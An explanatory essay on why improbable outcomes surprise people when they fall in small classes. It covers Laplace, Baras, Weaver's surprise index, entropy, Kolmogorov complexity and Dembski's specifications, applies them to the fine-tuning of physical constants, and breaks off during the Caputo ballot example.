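# Why a random outcome's class, not its uniqueness, makes it surprising, and what this means for life-permitting physical constants

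## Why some improbable outcomes surprise us and others do not

Any exact result of a long random process is improbable. A hundred coin tosses or a shuffled deck of cards produces one of an enormous number of possible arrangements, and nearly all of them would leave people indifferent, though a few would surprise them. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed some two centuries ago that people sort the possible results into groups and are surprised when the actual result falls in a very small group. Philosophers and physicists have applied this idea to the dispute over whether it needs explaining that the constants of physics have values that allow life.

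Dan Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, illustrates the puzzle with two ordinary-looking dice. You roll each die ten times, getting 1642346124 with one and 5555555555 with the other. Ten rolls of a six-sided die have 6¹⁰, or 60,466,176, possible sequences, and on a fair die each of these two has the same probability, about one in 60 million. Yet hardly anyone would think twice about the jumbled sequence, while the run of fives would make most people suspect the die. The jumbled sequence needs no special explanation because the die had to land in some sequence. The same is true of the fives, and Baras admits that it is hard to explain why we find this reasoning convincing in one case but not the other.

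Improbability alone does not make an outcome surprising. In *Introducing an idea*, the draft first chapter of a later book, Baras describes a sandbox with a unique arrangement of grains. Nobody wonders why the grains are arranged that way. But if the smaller stones in a container end up at the bottom every time you shake it, that does seem to need an explanation, even to a person who has no idea what it is. If surprise grew with the improbability of the exact result, the sandbox should surprise us far more than ten fives in a row.

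### Outcomes and classes

An *outcome* is one fully specified result of a random process, such as the sequence 1642346124 from ten rolls of a die. A *class*, which mathematicians call an event, is a set of outcomes that share a stated feature. "All ten rolls show the same face" describes a class with six members, one for each face of the die. "The rolls add up to 33" describes a much larger class, which includes 1642346124.

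A *partition* divides all possible outcomes into classes so that each outcome falls in exactly one. Sorting the sequences by whether all ten faces match gives two classes, one with six sequences and the other with 60,466,170. Sorting them by their total gives a different partition, with 51 classes, since the total can be anything from 10 to 60. *Coarse-graining* means describing a result by its class instead of its exact details. For example, reporting that the faces "all matched" coarse-grains the result, because it leaves out which face came up.

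Each sequence of ten rolls of a fair die has a probability of one in 60,466,176, however the sequences are grouped into classes. The classes themselves can have very different probabilities. The chance that all ten rolls match is about one in ten million, and the chance that they do not is nearly one.

### Laplace on the extraordinary

Laplace based a definition on this inequality between classes. It appears in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (developed from a 1795 lecture and published in English in 1902), under his sixth general principle, a rule for reasoning from an observed event back to its probable cause. He begins by arguing that regular combinations come up less often only because there are fewer of them. He rejects the view, which he attributes to some philosophers, that twenty heads in a row is by its nature harder for a coin to produce than a mixture of heads and tails,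 because that would require earlier tosses to influence later ones.

Laplace writes that we mentally sort all possible events into classes, and "we regard as extraordinary those classes which include a very small number." A hundred heads in a row seems extraordinary because we divide the possible series into regular ones, whose order is easy to grasp, and irregular ones, which are vastly more numerous.

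Two further examples show how surprise depends on the way we divide outcomes into classes. Someone draws the only white ball from an urn of a million balls, the rest of which are black. Someone else draws 475813 from an urn of a million numbers. Each draw had a probability of one in a million. Laplace calls the white ball extraordinary because we form only two classes, one for each colour, and one of them has a single member. The number 475813 strikes us as ordinary because we compare the numbers one by one, without dividing them into classes, and see no reason to expect any one more than another.

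Suppose an urn holds a million numbered balls and only ball 475813 is white. If that ball is drawn, a clerk who records only numbers will find the result unremarkable, while a bystander watching the colours will be astonished. Both see the same outcome, with the same probability. On Laplace's definition, then, an outcome is extraordinary only relative to a partition, which is a way of dividing the possible outcomes into classes.

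The definition has two weak points. The first is that Laplace counts the members of a class, but a class with few members is improbable only if all outcomes are equally possible, a condition he states in his second principle. If a die is loaded so heavily that it nearly always lands on five, there are still only six sequences in which all the faces match, but one of them will come up most of the time. This problem is fairly easy to repair. George Schlesinger revived the idea in 1991, and in the version that Baras draws from his work in *Calling for Explanation* (2020), what matters is whether the type a fact belongs to is highly improbable, not how many members it has.

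The other, deeper weakness is that Laplace describes a habit ("We arrange in our thought") without saying in this passage what would make one arrangement better than another. Someone who had bet a fortune on 475813 would divide the numbers into that one and all the rest, and would find the draw as extraordinary as the white ball. Laplace also does not infer a cause from the smallness of a class alone. When he finds letters on a table that spell *Constantinople*, he rules out chance by comparing it with the explanation that someone arranged them.

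### Constants that permit life

Physical theories contain constants that physicists have to measure because the theories do not supply their values, such as the mass of the electron and the strength of the force that binds atomic nuclei. Nick Bostrom, in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), puts the number of these free parameters in the best current theories at about twenty. The theories also leave open some of the universe's initial conditions, such as how fast it first expanded. A *parameter set* is one complete assignment of values to these constants and initial conditions, and it corresponds to one exact sequence of dice rolls.

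Some parameter sets would have ruled out life. Bostrom explains that in the classical big bang model, a slightly faster early expansion would have left only thinning hydrogen gas, with no galaxies, and a slightly slower one would have ended in collapse soon after the beginning. *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (Adams, 2019) reviews such constraints and finds that both the constants in the laws of physics and the parameters of cosmology must fall within certain ranges for a universe to form structures such as stars and ultimately support life. The *life-permitting class* contains all the parameter sets with which life could arise.

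*Fine-tuning* is the claim that life-permitting parameter sets are a very small part of the possible ones. Barnes (2011), in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life*, defines it in nearly the same way and distinguishes it from claims that people often confuse with it, such as that our universe is the best possible one for life or that life has to be based on carbon. Engineers fine-tune their machines, but the term does not imply a designer here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry explains.

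Many writers define fine-tuning slightly differently. Friederich (2026), in *Fine-Tuning*, the revised version of that entry, describes situations in which a phenomenon depends sensitively on parameter values that lie within extremely narrow ranges. Life could depend sensitively on our constants without the life-permitting class being small, because a small change to them might destroy all life even if a great many quite different parameter sets would also permit it. An argument from the size of a class must therefore show that the class is small within the whole range of possibilities, which requires some way of measuring size across that range.

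### The objection and the reply

Even if the class of life-permitting parameter sets is tiny, many people deny that our universe's set needs explaining, for the same reason that a jumbled roll of dice doesn't. Some set had to be the actual one. If all sets were equally improbable, ours was no less likely than the set for a universe of thin gas. Anyone who asks for an explanation of ours because it was improbable must therefore ask for one whatever the universe had been like. This is the *equal-improbability objection*. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made it in 1990, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Gould grants that any complex historical outcome, including intelligent life on earth, adds up so many improbabilities that it looks absurdly unlikely. "But something has to happen," he goes on, and we could marvel at any outcome because slightly different laws of nature would have prevented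 it.

According to the grouping reply, the objection compares single parameter sets when it should compare classes of them. If the life-permitting class is a very small part of the possibilities, a parameter set picked at random would almost certainly fall outside it, even though every set is equally likely.

Both sides can accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether "life-permitting" divides the possibilities as "white" divides the balls in Laplace's urn, or whether people chose the category to fit the result after seeing it, as they could with 475813. It is also far from obvious that anything in cosmology corresponds to a random draw.

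### Three questions in one word

Much of this dispute depends on what "surprising" means. People use the word for an outcome that surprises them, one that merits surprise, or one that gives them reason to doubt that chance produced it. An outcome can be surprising in one of these senses but not in another.

Baras and Oded Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?* (2022), distinguish being surprised from having good reason to be. Suppose you come home on your birthday, walk past your friends' bicycles outside the building without realizing why they are there, and are surprised when your friends shout from behind the door. You had every reason to expect the party, so Baras and Na'aman consider your surprise misplaced, in roughly the way that fear of a harmless animal is misplaced. They point out that philosophers switch between the two senses without noticing. For example, Paul Horwich,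 whose 1982 account of surprise later writers on fine-tuning have relied on, moves within a single paragraph from what can *reasonably* surprise us to what does or does not surprise us.

Doubting chance is also different from being surprised. The *chance hypothesis* is that the outcome was produced at random, with no tendency towards the class in question. If you won a million dollars in a lottery, you would be very surprised, as Baras observes, but you would have no reason to think that anything except luck was involved. After a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row, nobody is surprised when the next toss is heads too, yet there is as much reason as ever to believe that something other than chance is at work.

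An outcome can also merit surprise without giving any reason to doubt that it happened by chance. Baras and Na'aman hold that if a coin you *know* to be fair lands heads time after time, this deserves surprise because the pattern is striking in itself, even if it gives you no reason to revise your beliefs about the coin.

When discussing chance, philosophers often say that a fact "calls for explanation". In *Calling for Explanation*, Baras lists several meanings of this metaphor. It can mean that the fact moves us to look for an explanation, that we have a practical reason to look for one, or that we have reason to believe one exists even before anyone finds it. A funding agency might sensibly pay for research into the constants because an answer would be so valuable, even if it had no reason to think there is one. Fine-tuning arguments for a designer or many universes depend on having reason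 to believe that an explanation exists, and other evidence can outweigh that reason.

The die that landed on five ten times shows that an outcome can feel very surprising even when the evidence points to chance. If you had examined the die thoroughly before rolling it and collected conclusive evidence that it was fair, the ten fives would probably surprise you more than they would have otherwise. But, as Baras argues, you should conclude that they were a coincidence.

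Gould says that any particular outcome "must stun us" by its improbability. That is wrong as a description of what people feel, since the arrangement of a sandbox stuns nobody. His remark is much stronger as a point about evidence. The improbability of an exact outcome does not by itself give us reason to doubt chance, because if the outcome was due to chance, something equally improbable was bound to happen. A defender of the grouping reply has to answer this point about evidence, and appealing to how astonishing life-permitting constants feel will not be enough.

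## How grouping turns equally likely outcomes into unequal classes

Nobody in the dispute contests that the probability of a class is the sum of its members' probabilities. The grouping reply starts from this rule, which allows equally likely outcomes to form classes that are not equally likely. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, lists this additivity among the conditions that define a measure, the general mathematical notion of size that includes probability. If a process has N equally likely outcomes, each has probability 1/N, and a class with m members has probability m/N.

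Laplace uses an error by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert to show how easily a class can be mistaken for an outcome. The chance of getting heads at least once in two tosses is 3/4, because three of the four equally likely sequences (HH, HT, TH and TT) contain a head. D'Alembert reasoned that a player who gets heads on the first toss can stop there, which leaves only three cases: heads at once, tails then heads, and tails twice. He treated these as equally likely and got 2/3. But "heads at once" is a class with two members, HH and HT, so its probability is 1/2. Adding the 1/4 for tails then heads gives 3/4.

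### A hundred coins and twenty dice

A hundred tosses of a fair coin can produce 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, each with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. They can be grouped by their number of heads. Only one sequence has 100 heads. A hundred sequences have 99, because the single tail can fall on any toss, and 4,950 have 98. The counts rise steeply towards the middle, where about 10²⁹ sequences have exactly 50 heads.

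Even this largest class has a probability of only about 0.08, so a prediction of exactly 50 heads will usually be wrong. The wider class of sequences with between 40 and 60 heads has about 1.22 × 10³⁰ members, or roughly 0.96 of the total. A hundred tosses will therefore nearly always produce one of these sequences, even though each is as improbable as a hundred heads.

Twenty rolls of a die give an example at the other extreme. There are 6²⁰ possible sequences, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A tiny class of them consists of a block of one, two or three rolls repeated to the end. Six sequences repeat a single face. Of the 36 possible blocks of two, six (such as 44) also repeat a single face, so blocks of two add only 30 sequences. Blocks of three add 210 of a possible 216 for the same reason, though their last copy is cut off after two rolls because twenty is not a multiple of three. The class therefore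 has 246 members and a probability of about 7 in 10¹⁴. Someone who made twenty rolls every minute would wait about 28 million years, on average, to see one.

That figure depends heavily on which sequences we include in the class. If we also include blocks of up to ten rolls, the class grows to more than 70 million sequences, and its probability rises about 300,000-fold, to roughly 2 in 100 million.

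### Weaver's surprise index

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a way to measure how surprising a result is. He began with a thirteen-card bridge hand, as Bunescu and Uduehi recount in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language* (2022). There are more than 635 billion possible hands, all equally likely, yet not every deal surprises the players. Weaver concluded that a result is surprising when its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the alternatives.

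His *surprise index* divides the expected probability of the result by the probability of what actually occurred. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ and result i occurs, the index is

(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ

The squares come from averaging the probability of whichever result occurs. That probability is p₁ when result 1 occurs, which happens with probability p₁, so result 1 contributes p₁ × p₁ to the average. The sum also equals the chance that two independent runs of the process give the same result.

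In a fair lottery with N tickets, each ticket has a probability of 1/N. The numerator of the surprise index is the sum of the squared probabilities, N × (1/N)² = 1/N, and dividing it by the winning ticket's probability, 1/N, gives 1. Cook (2024) points out in *A surprising result about surprise index* that this holds for any N, so the winning ticket in a lottery of a billion is no more surprising than the winner in a lottery of ten. Cook contrasts this with the number of legs a randomly chosen person has. Nearly everyone has two, so the index is about 1 for two legs and large for any other number.

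The numerator can never exceed 1, so a result can score a thousand only if its probability is one in a thousand or less. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) states that an event must be rare to be surprising, but that rarity alone is not enough.

Suppose a hundred tosses of a fair coin all come up heads. If we treat each sequence as a separate result, there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely results, and the index is 1. If we instead group the sequences into "all heads" and "everything else", the second class has a probability so close to 1 that the index's numerator is also almost exactly 1. Dividing by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the probability of all heads, gives an index of about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The index changed only because we grouped the sequences differently.

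The same hundred heads can have many other scores:

| How we divide the sequences | Class containing 100 heads | Its probability | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence separately | That sequence | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 |
| By the first toss | First toss heads | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40 to 60 heads, or any other number | Any other number | about 0.035 | about 26 |
| By the number of heads | 100 heads | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 7 × 10²⁸ |
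| All heads, or everything else | All heads | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

In three of these rows, the class contains only the one sequence and has the same tiny probability, yet the scores differ greatly because the index also depends on how we group the sequences that did *not* occur. If we keep those sequences separate, each is as improbable as the hundred heads, but if we group them together, they form a single alternative that is almost certain.

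The index also doesn't depend on whether a sequence is orderly. If we divide the possibilities into any one jumbled sequence of heads and tails and all the other sequences, and the jumbled one comes up, its index is also 1.3 × 10³⁰. Weaver's formula, like Laplace's definition, doesn't specify which partition to use.

Later formulas have the same limitation. The statistician I. J. Good thought Weaver's choice of average was somewhat arbitrary. One of his alternatives takes the information content of the result (the negative logarithm of its probability) and subtracts the average information content of all possible results. With logarithms to base 2, a hundred heads scores 0 bits if each sequence is its own class, about 96 if we group sequences by their number of heads, and almost exactly 100 if the only two classes are all heads and everything else.

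Good later favoured a different measure, the total probability of all results that are no more probable than the one observed. Bunescu and Uduehi describe a flaw in it. If a million lottery tickets have very slightly different chances of winning and the least likely one wins, the total is only about one in a million, although that ticket was hardly less likely to win than any other. Weaver's index would remain close to 1.

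The choice of partition also matters in practice. Bunescu and Uduehi wanted to detect jokes and metaphors from the probabilities that a language model assigns to words. After "an infestation of", a reader strongly expects a pest, so "Congressmen" is surprising. But because the probability is divided among many words for pests, no single word is very probable, and a measure that compares "Congressmen" with the most probable word can miss the surprise. Bunescu and Uduehi therefore added up the probabilities of all the words above a threshold and compared the actual word's probability with this total, which in effect groups the likely words into one class.

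When they tested several measures on edited news headlines and metaphors, plain information content, which makes no comparison with the alternatives, predicted creative language at least as well as any measure of surprise. Combining the two worked best. So their experiments do not show that only relative improbability matters. But the experiments were about spotting creative writing, and an unusual word may be a sign of creativity for reasons other than surprise.

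### Microstates and macrostates

The term "coarse-graining" comes from statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large systems, such as a gas, from the motions of their particles. Each outcome is a *microstate*, which specifies the position and velocity of every molecule in the gas. A *macrostate* is a class of microstates that fit the same, far cruder description. For example, Lebowitz (2007), in *From Time-symmetric Microscopic Dynamics to Time-asymmetric Macroscopic Behavior*, suggests giving the energy and the number of particles in each half of the box, to within some accuracy. *Entropy growth during free expansion of an ideal gas* (2021) uses only the number of particles in the left half.

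Positions and velocities vary continuously, so we cannot count microstates as we count sequences of coins. Physicists instead measure the volume that a macrostate takes up in the space of all possible microstates. They treat microstates as equally probable in the sense that regions of equal volume in this space, at a given energy, have equal probability. This is an assumption, which Lebowitz calls the natural choice. He adds that many other assignments of probability would serve equally well, because macrostates differ so enormously in volume.

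In a thin gas, where the molecules hardly affect one another, checking which half of the box each molecule is in at some instant would be like tossing a coin for each. With ten molecules, you would find all of them in the left half about once in every 1,024 checks. With a hundred, the probability would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as for a hundred heads. A container of ordinary size holds roughly 10²³ molecules, and Chakraborty gives the volume of the "all in one half" macrostate, relative to that of the gas spread through the container, as roughly (1/2) raised to the power 10²³. As a decimal, that number would have about 3 × 10²² zeros between the point and the first nonzero digit.

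If all the gas were in the left half of the box, its exact microstate would be just as probable as any particular microstate of a gas that filled the box. It would still be astonishing, because almost all possible microstates belong to macrostates in which the gas is spread out evenly. The fraction of molecules in the left half typically differs from one half by only a trillionth or two, while the proportion of heads among a hundred tossed coins commonly differs from one half by five percentage points. The classes become far more unequal as the number of molecules or coins grows.

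This also explains why a gas spreads out when someone removes a wall confining it to half of a container. The volume of possible microstates grows by a factor of about 2 to the power N, where N is the number of molecules. Lebowitz notes that for a mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) this factor is far larger than the ratio of the volume of the known universe to that of a proton. The gas needs no tendency toward disorder to spread out, because the motion of its molecules almost inevitably takes it into the macrostates that occupy nearly all of this volume. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann defined the entropy of a microstate as proportional to the logarithm of the volume of its macrostate, so two microstates in the same macrostate always have the same entropy.

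Rovelli (2018), in *Where was past low-entropy?*, concludes that a microstate by itself cannot be typical or untypical, since each one is "individually maximally atypical". We see glasses break and never see the fragments reassemble, but the chance of seeing any exact motion of so many atoms is negligible, whether a glass is breaking or re-forming. The chances differ only when we group the motions under descriptions such as "a glass breaking". Picking out one quantity that is far from its average does not make a microstate untypical either, because a large system has so many quantities that at least one will nearly always be far from its average.

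Rovelli uses balls moving without friction on a billiard table to show that whether entropy rises or falls can depend on the grouping. If we paint red every ball that starts in the left half and count the red balls there as time passes, we find all of them at first and only about half later, so the entropy defined by this count generally rises. We could instead film the same motion, see which balls end up on the left, and count those. About half of them start on the left and all of them end there, so the entropy defined by this second count generally falls.

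Most physicists would find the second count contrived, since nobody could make it until the motion was over. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) distinguishes all the mathematically possible partitions of the microstates from the much smaller set that the physical description allows. That distinction needs a physical justification, because the arithmetic works equally well for any partition.

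### Whether an ordinary sequence is a rare event at all

So far, we have treated every exact sequence as a very improbable event and tried to explain why this usually does not matter. A more radical solution is to deny that anything improbable happens when we get an ordinary sequence. On this view, if rare events are rare, we should not be able to produce one whenever we like by tossing a coin ten times.

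This solution relies on the fact that, in probability theory, a set containing just one outcome does not have to count as an event. A probability model has three parts: the set of possible outcomes, a list of events called the *event space*, and a rule that gives each event a probability. If the event space includes a set of outcomes, it must also include the set of all the other outcomes. If it includes two sets, it must also include their union (the outcomes in at least one of them) and their intersection (the outcomes in both).

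For two coin tosses, a valid event space can consist of "the tosses match", "the tosses differ", the certain event and the impossible event. In this model, "the tosses match" has probability 1/2, but HH has no probability because it is not an event.

Someone who tosses a coin ten times and watches only for ten of a kind has a similar event space. If the coin produces HTTHTHHTHT, this person observes the event "not all the same", which has a probability of 1,022/1,024. Ten heads would belong to the event "all the same", which has a probability of 1/512, and would rightly cause surprise. If the person had written down HTTHTHHTHT before the first toss and was watching for it, that sequence would be an event too, and its appearance would be startling. Supporters of this view compare the observer to a thermometer. Any exact temperature on a continuous scale has a probability of zero, but a thermometer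 registers only a range of values as wide as its margin of error.

However, people who watch a series of tosses usually notice each toss. "The first toss is heads" seems a reasonable event, and it isn't rare. But once each toss's result counts as an event, the rule about intersections brings back everything the proposal was meant to exclude. With two tosses, "the first is heads" contains HH and HT, while "the second is heads" contains HH and TH. Their intersection contains only HH, so HH must be an event, with probability 1/4. With fifty tosses, the same reasoning makes every exact sequence an event with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* describes the same effect using partitions: each two-way variable divides the possibilities into two blocks, and combining the variables keeps every distinction that any of them makes.

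A defender can reply that we can use one model for the whole series, in which the only events are "all the same" and "not all the same", and another for the current toss, in which the only events are heads and tails. The rule about intersections applies within each model and does not require us to combine them. Probability theory allows this, and people plausibly do it when they follow a game toss by toss while watching for a long run.

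This reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the proposal much less radical. Anyone who remembers all ten tosses and believes they were independent can work out that the exact sequence had a probability of 1/1,024. Someone who wanted to sell bets on exact sequences would have to do so. The restricted model shows that we can ignore this number for some purposes, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong or doesn't exist.

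We can also count exact sequences as events and still accept the saying that rare events are rare. Any particular rare event is unlikely, but it can still be likely that *some* rare event will occur, since the coin has to land in one sequence or another and each exact sequence is rare.

When the number of outcomes is finite, choosing an event space amounts to choosing a partition, because the events are the classes of the partition and their combinations. Restricting the event space is therefore the same as coarse-graining the outcomes. Someone who watches ten coin tosses only for HTTHTHHTHT would observe ten heads as the highly probable event "some other sequence", and the rules for event spaces permit this partition.

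## Which classes count

There is a serious difficulty with Laplace's idea: probability theory lets us group any outcomes we like into a class, so every outcome belongs to some tiny class. The dice sequence 1642346124, for example, is the only member of the class "rolls that give 1642346124". If belonging to a tiny class were enough to make a result surprising, any ten rolls of a die would surprise us.

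Every outcome also belongs to very large classes. Ten fives in a row belongs to the class "every sequence except 1642346124", which is almost certain to occur. If belonging to a large class made a result ordinary, nothing would ever be surprising. So we need a way to distinguish a *relevant class*, whose low probability bears on whether its members should surprise us, from a class defined merely to include the result.

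### Improbable types

George Schlesinger, the philosopher who revived Laplace's idea, wrote of "types" instead of classes. As Baras and Na'aman summarize his proposal, a surprising fact is improbable both in itself and as a member of its kind. In one of Schlesinger's examples, which Bostrom recounts in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a tornado touches down in three places and destroys one house in each. The three houses were the only buildings that a certain person owned. No neat explanation comes to mind, and Schlesinger concludes, against Horwich, that a fact can be surprising without one.

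In his 2020 paper *Calling for Explanation*, Baras illustrates the proposal with a die that lands 12345612345612345612 in twenty rolls, a result of the rare orderly type. He doesn't define "orderly", and how rare the type is depends on which repeating blocks we include. If we allow blocks of up to six rolls, as this sequence requires, the chance of an orderly result is about 1.5 in 100 billion.

Baras then sharpens the proposal to say that a fact calls for explanation if and only if, and because, it belongs to a *relevant* type that was very unlikely to have any instance. He drops the requirement that the fact itself be improbable, since a fact of a given type can never be more probable than that type having an instance.

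The probability in this definition cannot take account of everything we know, because once we have seen a result, its probability given all our knowledge is one. Baras imagines a die that has landed 343434… for hundreds of rolls. By now we should expect the pattern to continue, but it still plainly calls for explanation. The relevant probability is therefore the one we should have given the pattern based on the circumstances, such as the die's symmetry, ignoring how the rolls came out. Baras takes this idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who called the excluded information "inadmissible evidence". Baras admits that he knows of no precise theory of what to exclude.

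We should keep the rest of our background knowledge. If twelve rolls of a ten-sided die give 314159265359, many people will see nothing special until they learn that these are the digits of π rounded to twelve figures. The outcome and its probability haven't changed, but these people now know of a class they had overlooked.

### Can we recognize a relevant type without defining it?

Schlesinger thought that working scientists recognize at once which type an event belongs to, though they have never tried to say how. Baras supports him by arguing that we rely on similar unexplained judgements elsewhere. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate whether a healthy, middle-class man of 51 who rarely exercises will live another eleven years. The insurer must compare him with a group of similar people, but nobody shares all his characteristics, and different groups have different death rates. Insurers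 still choose groups well enough to make useful estimates.

The same problem arises in theories of knowledge. Whether a belief counts as knowledge seems to depend on the reliability of the method that produced it, and we can describe any method broadly or narrowly. The problem also arises in ordinary generalization. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each also fits the description "green if first examined before 2100, and otherwise blue". We expect future emeralds to be green, although philosophers still disagree about what makes "green" the right property to generalize. Baras concludes that if we can choose suitable types in these cases without a theory, the lack of one is not a strong objection to Schlesinger.

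This is a reasonable defence of the general approach, but it doesn't help much when people disagree about a particular type. An insurer who keeps choosing the wrong groups will find out from the claims, while someone who chooses the wrong type for a single unrepeatable result may never find out. Baras also concedes that the account is hard to test. Defenders of the account can probably find an improbable type for any result that seems striking, and they can deny that an improbable type is genuine when the result seems ordinary.

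Replacing types with expectations does not avoid the problem. In 2012 the philosopher David Harker proposed that a striking fact is an improbable one that conflicts with an expectation. But twenty rolls will very probably not produce 16423461244634562435, and if that counts as an expectation, every exact sequence conflicts with an expectation. Harker therefore has to distinguish real expectations from other highly probable statements. Baras suggests that if we have expectations only about types, the same facts may well be striking on both accounts.

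Baras later turned against the whole project. At the start of his 2022 book *Calling for Explanation*, which has the same title as the paper, he warns that he will conclude that "everybody should forget about this same idea". In a review of the book, the philosopher Harjit Bhogal counts eleven accounts of what makes facts striking that Baras rejects in a single chapter. Baras concludes that no single property unites the facts that seem to call for explanation. He agrees that we should be suspicious when a coin lands HTHTHT… for a long time, but he thinks we learn this from experience, because natural constraints often produce simple patterns and people who interfere with things tend to produce results that mean something to us.

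Bhogal is not convinced, partly because every simple pattern of coin tosses that Bhogal has ever seen was due to chance. There is also a risk of circularity, because our record of patterns that turned out to have explanations comes partly from scientists who refused to treat striking patterns as flukes. For example, the radiation left over from the Big Bang has almost exactly the same temperature in every direction, even in regions too far apart ever to have exchanged heat under the older Big Bang theories. Cosmologists found this uniformity disturbing in a way that a random-looking pattern of temperatures would not have been, and it helped persuade them to develop new theories of the early universe.

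Baras himself describes a case that experience doesn't seem to cover, in which scientists find a beautiful poem in a familiar language on every subatomic particle. He admits he has no full account of why we would be so sure this had an explanation. Even where experience does help, we need to group results to learn from it. Someone who has learned that simple patterns often have causes must still decide which patterns are simple.

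### Order and short descriptions

Mathematicians have an exact measure of the simplicity of a string of symbols, its *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Andrei Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff developed the idea in the 1960s. William Dembski, a mathematician and leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that some features of living things are evidence of a designer), applies it to coin tosses in *Specification* (2005), writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. He points out that the instruction "repeat '1' a hundred times" produces a hundred heads. Fifty heads followed by fifty tails need a slightly longer instruction, and most jumbled sequences have to be copied out in full.

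We can prove that simple strings are rare by counting programs, which are themselves strings of bits (0s and 1s). To shorten a string of n bits by more than k bits, we need a program with at most n − k − 1 bits. There is one program with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on, so the number of programs that are short enough is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

Each program outputs at most one string. Since there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, fewer than one in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. Of the possible results of a hundred tosses, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty.

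A string can be simple without looking simple. Dembski gives a sequence of a hundred coin tosses that begins 0100011011000001. It lists the binary strings in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001 and so on. Yet it has about as many heads as tails, and it includes seven tails in a row. Statistics teachers look for such runs to tell real coin tosses from sequences that students have made up, because students switch between heads and tails too often. About 80% of real series of a hundred tosses contain a run of at least six.

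Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, a program of fixed length can translate one into the other, so switching languages changes a string's complexity only by a limited amount. This hardly matters for extremely long strings, but it can matter a great deal for a hundred tosses, because the translating program may be longer than a hundred bits. We could design a language in which a one-bit instruction prints one particular jumbled sequence and a hundred heads need a long program. The proof that simple strings are rare would still hold in that language, but different strings would count as simple.

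Every sequence is therefore simple in some language, just as every sequence belongs to some tiny class. Measuring simplicity helps only if we choose the language without regard to the result. That is much easier than defining relevant types from scratch, since nobody designed the common programming languages to make a particular series of coin tosses look special.

Still, order cannot be the only thing that matters. Baras describes a thrown stone that darts around at random. Its path is disorderly and would take a long program to reproduce, yet it calls for explanation as much as any orderly run of dice. Schlesinger's account covers this case because random flight is a very improbable type of motion, given what we know about stones. The counting argument that simple strings are improbable assumes that all strings are equally likely, which is true for a fair coin but not for the paths of stones.

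### Classes chosen before the result

If we name a class before we see the result, we cannot have fitted it to the result. Suppose you toss a coin a hundred times and get a jumbled sequence. The next day, a friend who borrowed the coin reports getting the same sequence. Dembski, who tells this story, says you would naturally suspect a trick. The sequence has no pattern, but your tosses had already picked it out, and a fair coin had only one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of repeating it. Similarly, a lottery number that means nothing to anyone becomes remarkable if somebody correctly predicts it.

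The statistician Ronald Fisher built a method of testing hypotheses on this principle. To find out whether a coin favours heads, a researcher might decide to toss it ten times and reject the hypothesis that it is fair if it lands heads every time. The results that would lead to rejection form the *rejection region*. Here the region contains only ten heads in a row, which a fair coin has a one in 1,024 chance of producing. If the researcher chose the region after seeing the tosses, they could always find one that was improbable enough and contained the result, and they would end up rejecting every chance hypothesis.

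But statisticians do not always need to name the region first. They also reject a hypothesis when a result lies far out in a tail of the predicted distribution, because the hypothesis itself determines where the tails are. It also determines which results match it too well. Suppose somebody reports rolling a die six million times and getting each face exactly a million times. No other tally is more probable on a fair die, yet Dembski calculates its probability as about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. We would be right to suspect that the person had invented the figures. Fisher similarly suspected the results of Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which fit Mendel's theory so closely that Fisher blamed a gardening assistant for falsifying them.

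Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson, however, argued in 1998 that life-permitting constants cannot be a coincidence for anybody, because nobody could have specified that outcome before there was life. Bostrom tests their argument with an imaginary case. In an otherwise lifeless universe, an automaton picks a straw at random from a big bunch. A person who has been unconscious since the beginning of time will wake up only if the automaton picks the shortest straw. The person wakes up and learns how the experiment worked. Nobody could have thought about the shortest straw before the draw, but Bostrom's intuition is that the person should still find the result surprising. He admits that this is less obvious than if the person had been awake beforehand.

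Bostrom's intuition seems right to the extent that the lengths of the straws determine which one is shortest, whichever straw the automaton draws. We need a class that does not depend on the result. Choosing the class in advance guarantees this, but there may be other ways.

### Dembski's specifications

Dembski has long tried to say when a pattern noticed after the result is independent enough of it to count against chance. He calls such a pattern a *specification*. In his 1998 book *The Design Inference*, he required that we be able to describe the pattern using only our background knowledge, that the result fit the description, and that getting a result that fits it be very improbable on the chance hypothesis. He also required that this knowledge not change the result's probability if the chance hypothesis is true.

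One of his main examples is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey election official who had to decide which party would come first on the ballot. Caputo claimed to draw lots, but he put his own party, the Democrats, first in 40 of 41 elections.

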